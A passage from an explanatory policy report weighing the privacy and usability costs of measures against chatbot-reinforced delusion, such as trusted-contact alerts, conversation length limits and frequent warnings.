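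### Costs to privacy and to other users

A trusted contact can protect a user only by learning something about his private conversations. The user may be confiding in the chatbot because he is afraid of the relative who would be alerted, and a false alarm could expose him. The company also has to scan conversations to know when to send an alert. Removing names afterwards doesn't solve the privacy problem. *DelusionEval* did not release its longest conversation histories because they could not be reliably anonymized.

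Limits on length would affect many people who are in no danger. A programmer may need a chatbot all day, and a housebound person may value the company. Each time they started a new conversation, they would have to explain their work or illness again. A chatbot that questions every premise would also annoy a novelist who wants help with a fictional world. These burdens are easier to justify if a measure applies only when a conversation shows warning signs, but detecting those signs requires more monitoring.

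Warnings can also make people less accurate. Bücken and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had received no false information, but were warned about it anyway, answered fewer questions correctly than people who got no warning. If chatbots constantly told users to doubt them, some users would probably reject correct answers too, including good medical advice.
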